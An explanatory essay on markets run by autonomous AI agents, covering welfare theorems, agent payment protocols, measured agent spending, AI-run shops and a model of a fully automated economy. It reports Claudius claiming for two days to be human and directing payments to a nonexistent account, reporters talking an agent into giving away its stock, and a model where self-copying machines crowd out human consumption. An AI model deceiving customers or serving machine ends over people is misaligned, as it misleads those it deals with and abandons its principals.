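# Markets run by autonomous AI agents, and whether they can be steered toward human needs

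## How markets connect production to human needs, and what AI agents change

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, for instance by negotiating or paying, without anyone approving each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the agent economy is the set of markets in which AI agents trade with one another or with people. The subject is new. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) date OpenAI's first agent, Operator, which clicks and types its way around the web, to January 2025. By September of that year, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expected a vast agent economy to emerge by accident, with little separating it from the existing human economy.

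Whether that would be good for people depends on how markets serve them. In *The Moral Standing of the Market*, Sen (1985) observed that most people would die without access to markets, since they don't produce the things they need to survive. But markets don't respond to needs directly. Several steps connect a person's need to what a factory produces, and AI agents can now take part in every one.

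### From a need to a factory

1. A need is what a person requires to live and function. An agent with access to someone's medical records can notice a need, such as a prescription about to run out, before the person does.
2. A want is what the person would choose, which may be something else. An agent can shortlist and recommend, and in doing so it can shift what its principal wants.
3. Purchasing power is the money with which a buyer can back a want. An agent can hold a budget and decide which wants to spend it on.
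4. A bid is an offer to pay a certain sum. An agent can compare sellers, haggle and make the offer.
5. Bids and sellers' offers together settle a price. A seller's agent can set that price and revise it by the minute.
6. Prices steer production, since firms make more of whatever sells above its cost. An agent can order the inputs, plan the output and, in trades such as programming, do the work.

Tomašev and colleagues imagine two personal AI assistants trying to book the same holiday lodging for the same date. One user cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. The assistants bid against each other, with no human handling the budget, the bids or the price. One assistant yields, and the other pays it for yielding. The one that yielded saves the money for a later request that matters more to its user.

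Economists usually start at the second link, taking wants as given, while philosophers have spent more time on the first. People want things they do not need, and sometimes do not want things they do need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* cites children's eating habits as evidence. The philosopher David Wiggins distinguished needs that depend on some optional purpose, as an arsonist needs a match, from things a human being must have to avoid harm. *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) rejects the details of Wiggins's account but reaches a similar view, that a person needs something when the quality of their life depends on it in a certain way.

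Critics reply that the line between needs and wants shifts over time. Refrigeration and internet access were once luxuries, and many people now call them needs. Critics also question who should decide what counts as a need. In James Griffin's example, a group of scholars would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment. The equipment is arguably what they need, yet it would be odd to force it on them. This objection applies to any agent that overrides its principal's wishes for the principal's own good. It is much weaker in the core cases of food, water and urgent medicine, where hardly anyone disputes the need and the usual obstacle is money. Markets respond to wants only in proportion to purchasing power, so people with no money cannot bid for what they need.

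### What a price carries

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, used the example of tin to show how prices coordinate producers and users. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A canning firm that knows nothing of the cause responds by using less tin or switching to another material. The switch raises demand for the substitute, so its other users economise too, and people who can supply more of either material have a reason to do so. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although nobody has given an order and perhaps only a handful know what happened. Hayek argued that the relevant knowledge is scattered across all these people and that no central office could collect it in time, whereas the price condenses it into one number.

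Hayek thought it very significant that users of tin do not need to know why it has become scarce. This has a drawback once machines are among the final buyers. A wiring factory sees the same rise in the price of copper whether the demand comes from hospitals or data centres, and nobody can tell from the price which use does people more good.

### What competition guarantees

The first welfare theorem is a precise form of the claim that this process works well. In its classical version, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, provided certain conditions hold. In equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and in a competitive market supply also equals demand. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the theorem for economies with advanced AI.

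Buyers and sellers must take prices as given, meaning that none of them can move the price, alone or by coordinating with others. Markets must be complete, meaning that everything people care about has a price, including things delivered later or only in some circumstances, such as a course of medicine next winter if there is an epidemic. There must be no unpriced harms, such as smoke from a plant that doesn't pay for the damage to the lungs of people downwind. Buyers must also meet a less well-known condition: they must have well-defined preferences, and there must always be some small change to what they have that they would prefer.

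The proof starts from a rearrangement of goods that would make one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains could not have afforded her new bundle at the going prices, or she would have bought it already. Nobody else's new bundle can be cheaper than their old one, because they could have bought it and spent the difference to make themselves better off. Together, the new bundles would therefore cost more at those prices than everything the economy had to offer. But competitive firms were already producing the most valuable output they could at those prices, so the rearrangement is impossible.

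That argument includes nothing about needs and no condition on who has the money. An economy in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves is Pareto efficient if giving up any of it would make the owner worse off.

### One dose of medicine

Suppose one dose of a medicine is for sale. A woman in mild discomfort is willing and able to pay 100. A man in danger can pay only 20, which is all he has. The seller raises the price until the man drops out just above 20, and the woman gets the dose.

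This outcome is Pareto efficient. Giving the dose to the man would make the woman worse off, and he cannot buy it from her, because it is worth 100 to her and he has 20. If a little over 80 were transferred from her to him before the sale, and she were rich enough to still bid 100, he would win. He would then refuse to sell her the dose for 100, so that outcome is also efficient. The second welfare theorem generalises this result. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Perrier's, states that a suitable redistribution of what people start with can turn any Pareto-efficient allocation into a competitive equilibrium, given some further technical conditions. In principle, then, one can correct the distribution of money and leave the market alone, but in practice somebody has to make the transfer.

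An observer could not tell from the bids alone that something had gone wrong. In the model of *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024), willingness to pay rises with both a buyer's taste for the good and the buyer's income. A planner who sees only total willingness to pay cannot separate the two, so a bid of 100 may come from a buyer who is desperate or one who is rich.

So when does a price find the people who need a thing most? Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity...*, gave a neat answer. In his model a person facing price $p$ demands

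$$x = A - B\lambda p + \varepsilon$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants, $\varepsilon$ is how far the person's need lies above or below the average, and $\lambda$ is what an extra dollar is worth to them: high for the poor, low for the rich, and 1 on average. The ideal share is the average share plus $\varepsilon$, which is what each person would buy if incomes were equal. Equal rations ignore $\varepsilon$, so their mean squared error is the variance of needs, $V[\varepsilon]$. The market gets $\varepsilon$ right and goes wrong through $\lambda$. Its error is $B^2\hat{p}^2V[\lambda]$, with $\hat{p}$ the price at which the market clears. Prices therefore beat rationing when

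$$V[\varepsilon] > B^2\hat{p}^2V[\lambda]$$

that is, when needs differ a lot and incomes do not. Where incomes are far apart, or everyone needs about the same amount, equal rations do better, and a higher clearing price tilts things further towards rationing. With a single dose the equal ration amounts to a coin toss, which gives the man in danger an even chance where the auction gave him none.

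The model is deliberately crude. Supply is fixed, need is unrelated to income, and the market is compared only with giving everyone an equal ration, not with having someone, such as a doctor, judge who needs the good most. Weitzman also left out what happens to the money buyers pay, and warned that this might matter more than anything he had included.

Societies sometimes set the market aside for goods like this. When Covid vaccines were scarce, Axios' *An economic tradeoff everyone agrees on* (2020) reported that no one was seriously proposing to let people pay to get vaccinated first. *An economic framework for vaccine prioritization* (Akbarpour, Budish and colleagues, 2024) finds a case for giving some groups the vaccine immediately and for free, but also finds that a carefully designed pricing scheme can help identify the people whose vaccination would do the most good.

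### Machine efficiency, and three claims about agents

Pareto efficiency is at least about people, or whoever counts as a consumer. Machine efficiency means judging an automated system by its output, speed or growth, whether or not people benefit. *Agentic Web* (2025) describes a similar idea without using the term. In it, agents produce workflows and datasets "not for human consumption, but for use by other agents". The paper argues that markets among such agents allow new forms of efficiency because they operate faster and in finer detail than people can coordinate.

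Goods made for machines can still serve people indirectly, as steel does. A dataset that one agent sells to another may, four sales later, make a bus ticket cheaper. The important difference between machine demand and human demand is that spending driven by machine demand ends in more or better machines rather than in people's consumption.

A model economy can satisfy the welfare theorems without serving human needs if its consumer is not a person. In *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (2026), the producers are AI agents and the consumer is the firm that directs them. Both welfare theorems hold, but "efficient" means efficient for the firm. Perrier writes a list of whose welfare counts into the model, and notes that an outcome can be efficient under one list and inferior under another.

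People who worry about agent economies tend to run three claims together. One is that agents may serve their principals badly. The difference between what an agent pursues and what is good for its principal is the delegation gap, which Perrier writes as a subtraction, the agent's objective minus the principal's welfare. In the medicine case, the man's agent might spend his 20 on something else. Hadfield and Koh point out that such errors can do damage beyond the individual purchase. If a million agents each misjudge their principals in their own way, and no buyer is large, the mistakes cancel out in total demand. If the agents share a bias, say towards one marketplace, the mistakes add up, and prices no longer reflect what people want. Producers then follow the wrong signal. (Against this, agents cut the cost of searching and comparing, which moves real markets nearer to the textbook one,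 and Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which agents' errors lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.)

Agents may also serve some principals very well at other people's expense. This can happen even when the delegation gap is zero, as when the woman's agent bids exactly as she would wish and the man goes without. Skill can matter as well as money. Tomašev and colleagues cite early experiments in which the more capable assistant negotiated the better deal for its user. Making every agent perfectly loyal would not reduce this problem and might make it worse.

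The most extreme claim is that the system may come to serve no human, rich or poor. For example, an automated plant might buy up the medicine's main ingredient to build more automated plants, which do the same, and no person ever consumes what they produce. Hadfield and Koh summarise a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. When buyers cannot perfectly tell the fast-copying machines from the well-behaved ones, the fast copiers take over and human consumption falls to zero. A real economy may not meet the model's assumptions.

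### Why growth settles none of this

Most of the available numbers measure size. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), for example, looks for signs of the transition in AI investment, AI adoption, industrial robots, data-centre electricity demand and labour-market projections. These measures can help show whether an agent economy is arriving, but not who benefits from it. Trade between agents doesn't show that people benefit either. In the experiments of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep running began to produce and exchange resources without any economic instructions, and nothing in the setting depended on whether a person gained.

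Some of the growth could be haggling. Tomašev and colleagues expect assistants to negotiate ever more frequently, each trying to get its user a better deal. They suggest that the extra computing and energy could be seen as effort spent reconciling people's preferences. That may be right, but the assistants' efforts could equally cancel out and leave everyone with the same deal as before, and the number of transactions would rise either way.

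Treating growth as a sign of harm would be just as mistaken. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that position. It takes the post-growth view, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries, and argues that AI developed in an economy that pursues endless growth will probably inherit the wrong aim. The paper observes that billions of people still cannot meet essential needs. That is a good reason not to equate growth with welfare, but it does not show that faster or cheaper production makes those needs harder to meet. If agents halved the cost of making the medicine, two doses might be for sale, and the man with 20 might get one.

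Each claim requires different evidence. To detect a delegation gap, researchers would compare what agents bought with what their principals would have chosen on reflection. To detect harm to third parties, they would check who paid more or went without. To tell whether an economy is drifting away from people altogether, they would trace its output to its final use and measure how much of it people consume.

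## What autonomous agents buy, sell and allocate today

Software was allocating goods and money long before language models. On stock exchanges, trading programs post prices and quantities and trade with one another in fractions of a second. Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026), an investor's report, counts high-frequency trading firms among the oldest examples of agents trading with agents. When a web page loads, advertisers' software bids for its ad space before the reader sees anything. Ride-hailing apps raise fares when riders outnumber nearby drivers, and airlines' systems reprice seats as a plane fills up.

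In each of these systems, a programmer decided in advance what the software would trade and where, and the programs exchange little besides numbers. An agent built on a language model can start from an instruction like "replace my kettle, under $40, by Friday". It then has to work out what makes a good kettle, choose among sellers that nobody has listed for it, and perhaps haggle in ordinary sentences. It is therefore useful for far more purchases than an ad bidder, but it also has more ways to get its user's wishes wrong.

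### One purchase, step by step

In the kettle example, once the user has given the instruction, the agent searches programs outside itself, such as a shop's catalogue. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) carries the agent's requests and the programs' answers. The agent then compares the results inside the model. None of the protocols described here handles that comparison, so the user may never learn why the agent chose one kettle over another.

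If the shop has an agent of its own, the two can negotiate, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) carries their messages. Next comes authorisation. The shop wants to know that a person really agreed to this, and Google's AP2 lets it check. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracking firm TRM Labs, describes AP2 as a framework for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchases. (A perfectly signed authorisation can still fail to match what the user wanted, as Splunk's *The Agent Economy* points out.)

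The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google developed with Shopify, Walmart and other retailers, connects the agent, the shop and the payment company to handle payment and delivery. According to the news site Tech Times, the shop remains the legal seller under UCP and runs its own checkout, so it also ships the order. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a rival standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP).

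If an agent orders the wrong kettle, a user who paid by card can dispute the charge, but the rules were written for orders placed by humans. Tech Times notes that Regulation E, the US rule on disputed electronic transfers, doesn't address an agent that departs from its instructions. The user, the company running the agent, the model's developer and the shop could each be responsible, and Visa finds no settled way to decide which of them is.

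Purchases by software from software follow a shorter route. Say an agent needs the text of a web page and a service sells it for a cent. Under x402, a protocol that Coinbase and Cloudflare started, the steps are as follows:

1. The agent requests the text.
2. The server replies with the web's error code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The agent sends the request again with a signed authorisation to pay.
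4. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
5. The server sends the text.

No person approves individual payments or can reverse them through a card company. Agents nearly always pay in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. According to Visa, the web's engineers reserved the HTTP 402 code for payments like this in the 1990s, but fixed card fees made tiny payments uneconomic, and the web came to rely on advertising instead.

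### What cheaper transactions would change

Each of these steps used to take somebody's time, and economists call the total a transaction cost. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because of such costs, since hiring people is cheaper than finding, briefing and contracting with an outsider for each small task. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that agents could dramatically cut the costs of searching, communicating and contracting.

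The gain from agents comes from trades that would otherwise not happen. If a second-hand lamp is worth $20 to a buyer and $12 to its owner, a sale would leave them $8 better off between them. But if finding each other and agreeing takes time and trouble worth $10, they won't trade. If an agent does that work for $1, the sale can go ahead and leave them $7 better off. Agents can also move work out of firms, because a company that can find and contract with outsiders cheaply has less reason to hire permanent employees.

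Handing a decision to an agent saves users effort but may lower the decision's quality, so a busy person might reasonably accept a slightly worse kettle to save an hour. Shahidi and colleagues also think the result depends on whether agents work within a single platform or across several. Both kinds already exist. Amazon's "Buy for Me" keeps search, payment and delivery inside Amazon, while UCP is meant to work across shops.

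Agents would also create new frictions, and the chapter names congestion and price obfuscation. Congestion is a risk because the effort of asking used to limit how many requests people sent. A householder who writes each message herself might ask three plumbers for a quote, but her agent could ask three hundred. If every household did this, each plumber would get a hundred times as many requests but no more jobs. Careful quotes would no longer be worth the effort, and a family with water coming through the ceiling would wait in the same queue as people who are only comparing prices. Giving plumbers their own agents would speed up replies but wouldn't increase the number of plumbers. One remedy would be to replace the lost effort with a small fee, such as a cent per request, which x402 makes practical.

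Obfuscation means making prices hard to compare, for example by moving part of the price into fees that appear late. An agent that reads every fee would defeat this, but sellers would then have a reason to invent tricks that work on agents. Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. They also expect agents to make new kinds of market feasible by lowering the cost of finding out what people prefer, checking who they are and enforcing contracts.

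### How much money agents move

The most quoted numbers come from x402, because anyone can inspect its payments. Tech Times reported that by late April 2026 about 69,000 active agents had made more than 165 million transactions worth roughly $50 million. The gross total looks about right, but much of the activity is neither commerce nor carried out by agents.

Some of this activity is wash trading, in which people pay themselves to make a service look busy. Visa paid for a study with the data firm Artemis that removed wash trades and test traffic, which reduced the total up to 21 April to $15.0 million. Visa puts the average payment at a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply an average of about 14 cents. Four Pillars reports that over three months ending in February 2026, Artemis's filter marked an average of 64% of x402 transactions as gamed, and 90% on the worst day. Artemis keeps the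 details of the filter secret so that people can't evade it, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check.

Hodge's September 2026 analysis is newer and discloses more of its method. It starts with every payment through known facilitators on three blockchains since May 2025, then excludes addresses that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. These exclusions cut the total value by about half.

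The remaining payments may still come from ordinary scripts, since a scheduled program and an AI agent leave identical records. Hodge therefore applies two tests. The loose test keeps payers whose payments average under a dollar and vary in size. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months, and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or buy from more than one seller. Agents account for 7.5% of the screened value under the loose test and 0.6% under the strict one. The last two amounts in the table are those percentages of Hodge's total.

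| Who counted, and what | Period | Transactions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Times, gross | to late April 2026 | 165 million | about $50 million |
| Visa, without wash trades and tests | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Hodge, gross | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Hodge, after three screens | same | not given | $25.6 million |
| Hodge, loose test for agents | same | not given | about $1.9 million |
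| Hodge, strict test for agents | same | not given | about $150,000 |

Even the loose test could miss real agents, because it classifies as a script any payer that always pays the same price. Hodge concedes that many agents may have one job and pay one service repeatedly. Still, agents' true spending would have to be many times the loose estimate for $50 million to be a fair description of it.

There is also little sign of growth. According to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, the monthly volume measured by Artemis fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. That drop may be a poor guide to agent activity, because Hodge found that speculation, much of it apparently the creation of joke cryptocurrencies, dominated the late-2025 traffic. Hodge estimates that agents move roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month through 2026.

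Investors in the field have reached similarly modest figures. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three counts for the same 30-day period: $24 million from x402's own website, about $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after Artemis's filter. Levine is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in crypto, and so presumably had a reason to favor the highest figure.

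Most of what agents buy this way is input for other software. Levine's examples are web scraping at a cent a query, browser sessions and image generation. One product provides contact data to sales teams, whose agents pay a few cents per request. Some of these purchases must contribute to things people consume, but the payment record covers only the first sale.

Agents can also hire people for errands through RentAHuman.ai, which opened in February 2026, at a reported $5 to $500 an hour. But Tech Times reports that researchers who watched the site for two weeks found about 83 visible active profiles and very few completed tasks. One request to pick up a package for $40 drew 30 applicants but went unfilled for days.

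This leaves out purchases that agents make with ordinary cards. Visa expects agents that book flights or manage subscriptions for people to stay mostly on cards. Those payments look much like any other online shopping and can't be counted from a public ledger. Consultants have forecast trillions of dollars of sales through agents by 2030, but hardly any public data on this kind of shopping exists yet, and the one large public attempt to sell through a chatbot went badly.

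### Why Instant Checkout failed

In September 2025 OpenAI added Instant Checkout to ChatGPT. Stripe, which ran the payments, announced that US users could buy from Etsy sellers in the chat and that over a million Shopify merchants would follow. OpenAI dropped the feature in March 2026.

OpenAI publicly explained its move away from Instant Checkout by saying that purchases would work more seamlessly in retailers' own apps inside ChatGPT, according to The Keyword. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch* relays a report that users researched products in the chat but didn't buy them there. It adds that Shopify's president counted only about a dozen Shopify merchants selling through AI tools of any kind. Tech Times says OpenAI hadn't built a way to collect sales tax or track stock at scale.

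Some of the missing sellers may have been willing to take part, since TechRound reports that Shopify's president said the company was still restricting access. The shortage of sellers also doesn't fully explain the shortage of buyers. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026), a trade blog post, says that fewer than 1% of shoppers completed a purchase at the buy button, against an industry average of 3 to 4%. If that is right, people mostly declined even where they could buy, although someone chatting about kettles may be further from a decision than someone on a shop's website.

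With ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, users confirmed the delivery details and paid, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), so the software never spent money on its own judgement. The feature's withdrawal therefore doesn't show whether autonomous buying works. Since then, most merchants with ChatGPT apps appear to send customers to their own sites to pay, according to Forrester.

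An AI assistant can affect what people buy even if it doesn't handle the payment. Activant Capital reports that roughly 49% of shoppers who use AI said they would consider a different brand or product if an assistant recommended it. So far, then, assistants may matter more for shaping what people want than for making payments.

### Shops run by agents

Selling tests an agent differently, because the agent has to set prices and keep a business solvent for months. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic worked with the AI-testing firm Andon Labs to have a version of its Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs staff did the physical work and, without telling the agent,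 acted as its wholesaler.

The shop lost money. Its largest loss came when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It then announced that it would end discount codes, but was handing them out again within days. For two days it claimed to be human and promised to make deliveries wearing a blue blazer.

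Claudius raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. This failure matters particularly for markets because when a seller ignores demand, its prices stop responding to what buyers bid.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models and expanded to New York and London. It could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks the required checks were among the most effective changes.

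Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed locking in a price for onions to be delivered in January, both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

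The improvement is real but hard to attribute to any one cause, since the models, tools and instructions all changed, and by then the staff had also grown tired of trying to cheat the machine. Human helpers still stocked the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase. Anthropic gives no figure for the cost of running the model. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that when reporters at the Wall Street Journal got a machine of their own, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock.

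In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, also built on Claude, $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco to turn into a profitable business. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna chose the goods and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day. People at Andon Labs had to help with the lease and permits.

etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the shop run by the AI agent Luna took in about $20,000 in its first five months and spent about the same on the AI. Rent was another $7,500 a month. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. etailment says a little over $60,000 of the budget was left, while Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says the shop was "down $62,000" a month earlier, so one of the two may have confused the money left with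 the money lost. Nobody ran a matching shop under a human manager for comparison, and many boutiques run by people on expensive streets also fail.

Luna was a kind employer, but its kindness cost the shop money. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close, and it gave no warning for 27 late arrivals. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson welcomed the kindness but said that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. If the same is true in real shops, owners who choose agents by their profits will tend to pick the more ruthless ones.

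The firm's café in Stockholm has done worse. Its agent, Mona, started out on Google's Gemini model with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that within about a month Mona had spent over $16,000 and taken in $5,700. Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suspected that Mona lost track of what it had already bought because earlier orders no longer fit in the text the model could process at once.

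Andon Labs later switched Mona to an OpenAI model, which ordered less, possibly too little. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a Vietnamese popular news report and not a strong source, says that Mona stopped buying fresh food altogether because unsold pastries were going to waste over the summer. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found an almost empty display and left. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, November 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

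## What would keep a fully automated economy producing for people

The shops that agents run today still need people to stock the shelves, sign the lease and approve purchases. If no human worked or managed anything, most working-age people would lose the wages they live on, and it isn't obvious why the economy would go on making things for them.

An economy without human labour could produce for people or for machines. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) call it a fallacy that firms will always need human customers, because machines could buy inputs for other machines, with server farms replacing agricultural farms. But people could remain customers without wages by spending income from capital or land, or payments from the state. Two papers from 2026 set out what would keep such an economy tied to people, one by looking at production and the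 other by looking at agents that buy on people's behalf.

### Production as a list of recipes

McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, describes an economy as a list of goods and a list of processes. A process is a recipe, such as one unit of electricity in and one loaf out. Process $k$ runs at a rate $z_k$, which can be zero but not negative. Nature supplies some things without any process, land for example. The net output of good $i$ is what remains for people after the factories have taken their inputs:

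$$x_i = e_i + \sum_k (b_{ki} - a_{ki})\,z_k$$

Here $e_i$ is the natural supply of good $i$, and $b_{ki}$ and $a_{ki}$ are the amounts of it that process $k$ makes and uses when it runs at a rate of one. Net output can't be negative, because factories can't use more of a good than there is.

People buy the net output at whatever prices clear the market. Some goods have no net output, such as an engine that is only used to make cars. McAllester calls these internal goods and sets their consumer price to zero. The economy's goal is to maximise consumption weighted by the prices people pay, $\sum_i p_i x_i$. McAllester likens buying to voting on what the economy should make.

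A plan counts as optimal if no small feasible change in the rates would raise the value of net output at current prices. This is a first-order condition, so a plan can meet it even when a very different plan would be better.

The words "at current prices" matter because a controller that maximised total spending might cut production to raise it. Suppose ten loaves would sell for 3 each, but five would sell for 7 each. The controller would bake five, collect 35 instead of 30, and leave people hungry. With the price held at 3, each loaf it cuts counts as a loss of 3, so it gains nothing by baking fewer. But the price changes with output, and McAllester notes that a controller would have to measure it repeatedly as it adjusted production.

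### Kantorovich's test

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a method, now known as linear programming, for finding the best plan in problems of this kind. The method also gives each scarce input a shadow price, the value that one more unit would add to the final goal. McAllester uses these prices to restate optimality, so that a plan is first-order optimal exactly when there are shadow prices for the internal goods at which every running process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

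Write $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for the shadow price of good $i$, with $\lambda_i = 0$ for anything people buy. The profit of process $k$ at a rate of one is then

$$\sum_i (b_{ki} - a_{ki})(p_i + \lambda_i)$$

which must be zero if the process is running, and zero or less if it is idle.

A plan that passes this test must be optimal. A small change speeds up or slows down running processes, which break even either way, and may start idle ones, which break even or lose money. So the total value of net output, counting shadow prices, can't rise. The part of that total from internal goods can't fall, because their net output is already zero and can't go negative, so the part people pay for can't rise. Conversely, every optimal plan has such prices, by a standard theorem on optimisation under constraints.

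Each factory can run the test itself, using only its recipe and the prices of its inputs and outputs. A central planner and a crowd of competing AI agents would therefore recognise the same plan as the best one. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* credits Kantorovich with concluding that planners could leave production decisions to lower levels without losing efficiency. Koopmans, who shared the prize, gave Kantorovich less credit in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975). He said that Kantorovich hadn't gone much beyond some early remarks on decentralising through prices, and that other economists had developed the idea. He also pointed out that perfect planning and perfect competition would both allocate resources efficiently, but that neither exists.

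Knowing what the best plan looks like does not guarantee reaching it. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (1975), Kantorovich said that decentralisation was possible "in principle", but that superiors judged real managers by actual prices, not theoretical ones. AI managers might follow the theoretical prices, known as shadow prices, more closely. Somebody would still have to get those prices right while the economy was changing, and McAllester leaves the design of that process open.

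### Ten units of electricity

Suppose an automated economy has 10 units of electricity a day. One unit can make either a loaf of bread, which people buy for 3, or a chip. A chip plus one more unit makes an appliance, which people buy for 8. Both prices are fixed, and they are known even when the good is not for sale.

Ten units of electricity are enough for ten loaves, worth 30, or five appliances, worth 40, with five units used for the chips and five for assembly. The best plan is therefore to make only appliances. One more unit of electricity would make another half an appliance, worth 4, so the shadow price of electricity is 4. A chip takes one unit to make, so its shadow price is also 4. At these prices the chip maker and the appliance maker break even, and a baker would lose 1 on every loaf.

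A plan of ten loaves fails this test. The baker breaks even only if electricity costs 3. An idle chip maker could then profit if chips cost more than 3, and an idle appliance maker could profit if they cost less than 5, so at any chip price at least one of them could profit. In a market, somebody would notice this and start making chips and appliances.

### A machine with its own money

Then a machine buyer with its own money starts paying 6 for each chip. Ten chips now sell for 60, so chip makers bid the price of electricity up to 6, and nobody can afford to use it to make anything people buy.

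| | People are the only buyers | A machine pays 6 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Price of electricity | 4 | 6 |
| Price of a chip | 4 | 6 |
| Profit on a loaf | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| Profit on a chip | 4 − 4 = 0 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Profit on an appliance | 8 − 4 − 4 = 0 | 8 − 6 − 6 = −4 |
| Output | 5 appliances | 10 chips |

People get nothing under this plan, but it passes Kantorovich's test just as the appliance plan did, because the one running process breaks even and neither idle process would profit. The result depends entirely on whose spending counts as final demand. Kantorovich's method takes the goal as given, and the mathematics works equally well whether the economy serves people or machines. Koopmans noted that in Soviet planning the planning body set the goal. McAllester replaces the planning body with human shoppers, and opens the paper with Lincoln's line about government of,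 by and for the people. Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* changes that line to describe an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines", which Korinek thinks is perfectly possible but not what people want.

McAllester's definition excludes the machine's bid, since only people's purchases set $p$. On that definition a chip is still worth 4, and five appliances are still the best plan. But a chip maker that pursues profit will sell the machine a chip for 6 if the chip costs it 4, so somebody has to stop the sale or make it unattractive. A tax of 2 on each chip sold to the machine would remove the profit, and a slightly higher tax would send the electricity back to appliances. To set the tax, an authority would have to know which buyers are spending for machines' ends and what a chip would be worth without those buyers, which the market price no longer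 shows.

The size of the machine's budget matters too. With only 20 a day, it would buy five chips at 4 each, and people would get two and a half appliances instead of five.

The 60 goes to whoever owns the electricity. If the machine owns it, the money returns to the machine. If people own it, they have 60 a day to spend, enough to buy five appliances at 12 each, which is what an appliance costs to make when chips and electricity are at 6. They can then match the machine's bid. Holding the appliance price at 8 implicitly assumed that people gain nothing from the boom.

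McAllester's model has no owners. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) adds them by giving each person some money $m_i$ and a share $E_i$ of a fixed asset that earns a rent $p$, so that a person's wealth is $m_i + pE_i$. Someone who owns none of the asset gains nothing when its rent goes up. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018) similarly ties the balance between humans and machines to control of resources, which in a market economy is determined by property rights. A fully automated economy could keep producing for people if they own a good part of it or if owners have to share the income, but Kantorovich's theorem implies neither condition.

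### What the test can miss

Even with no machine buyer, an economy can pass McAllester's test and serve people badly. The ten-loaf plan failed above only because the appliance had a known price of 8. In the model, a good that people can't currently buy has a price of zero. If the economy has never sold an appliance, the model assigns no value to making one, and the ten-loaf plan passes. McAllester concedes that the condition can overlook such improvements. This is a serious gap for human needs, because the goods that nobody offers include treatments for diseases that are currently untreatable.

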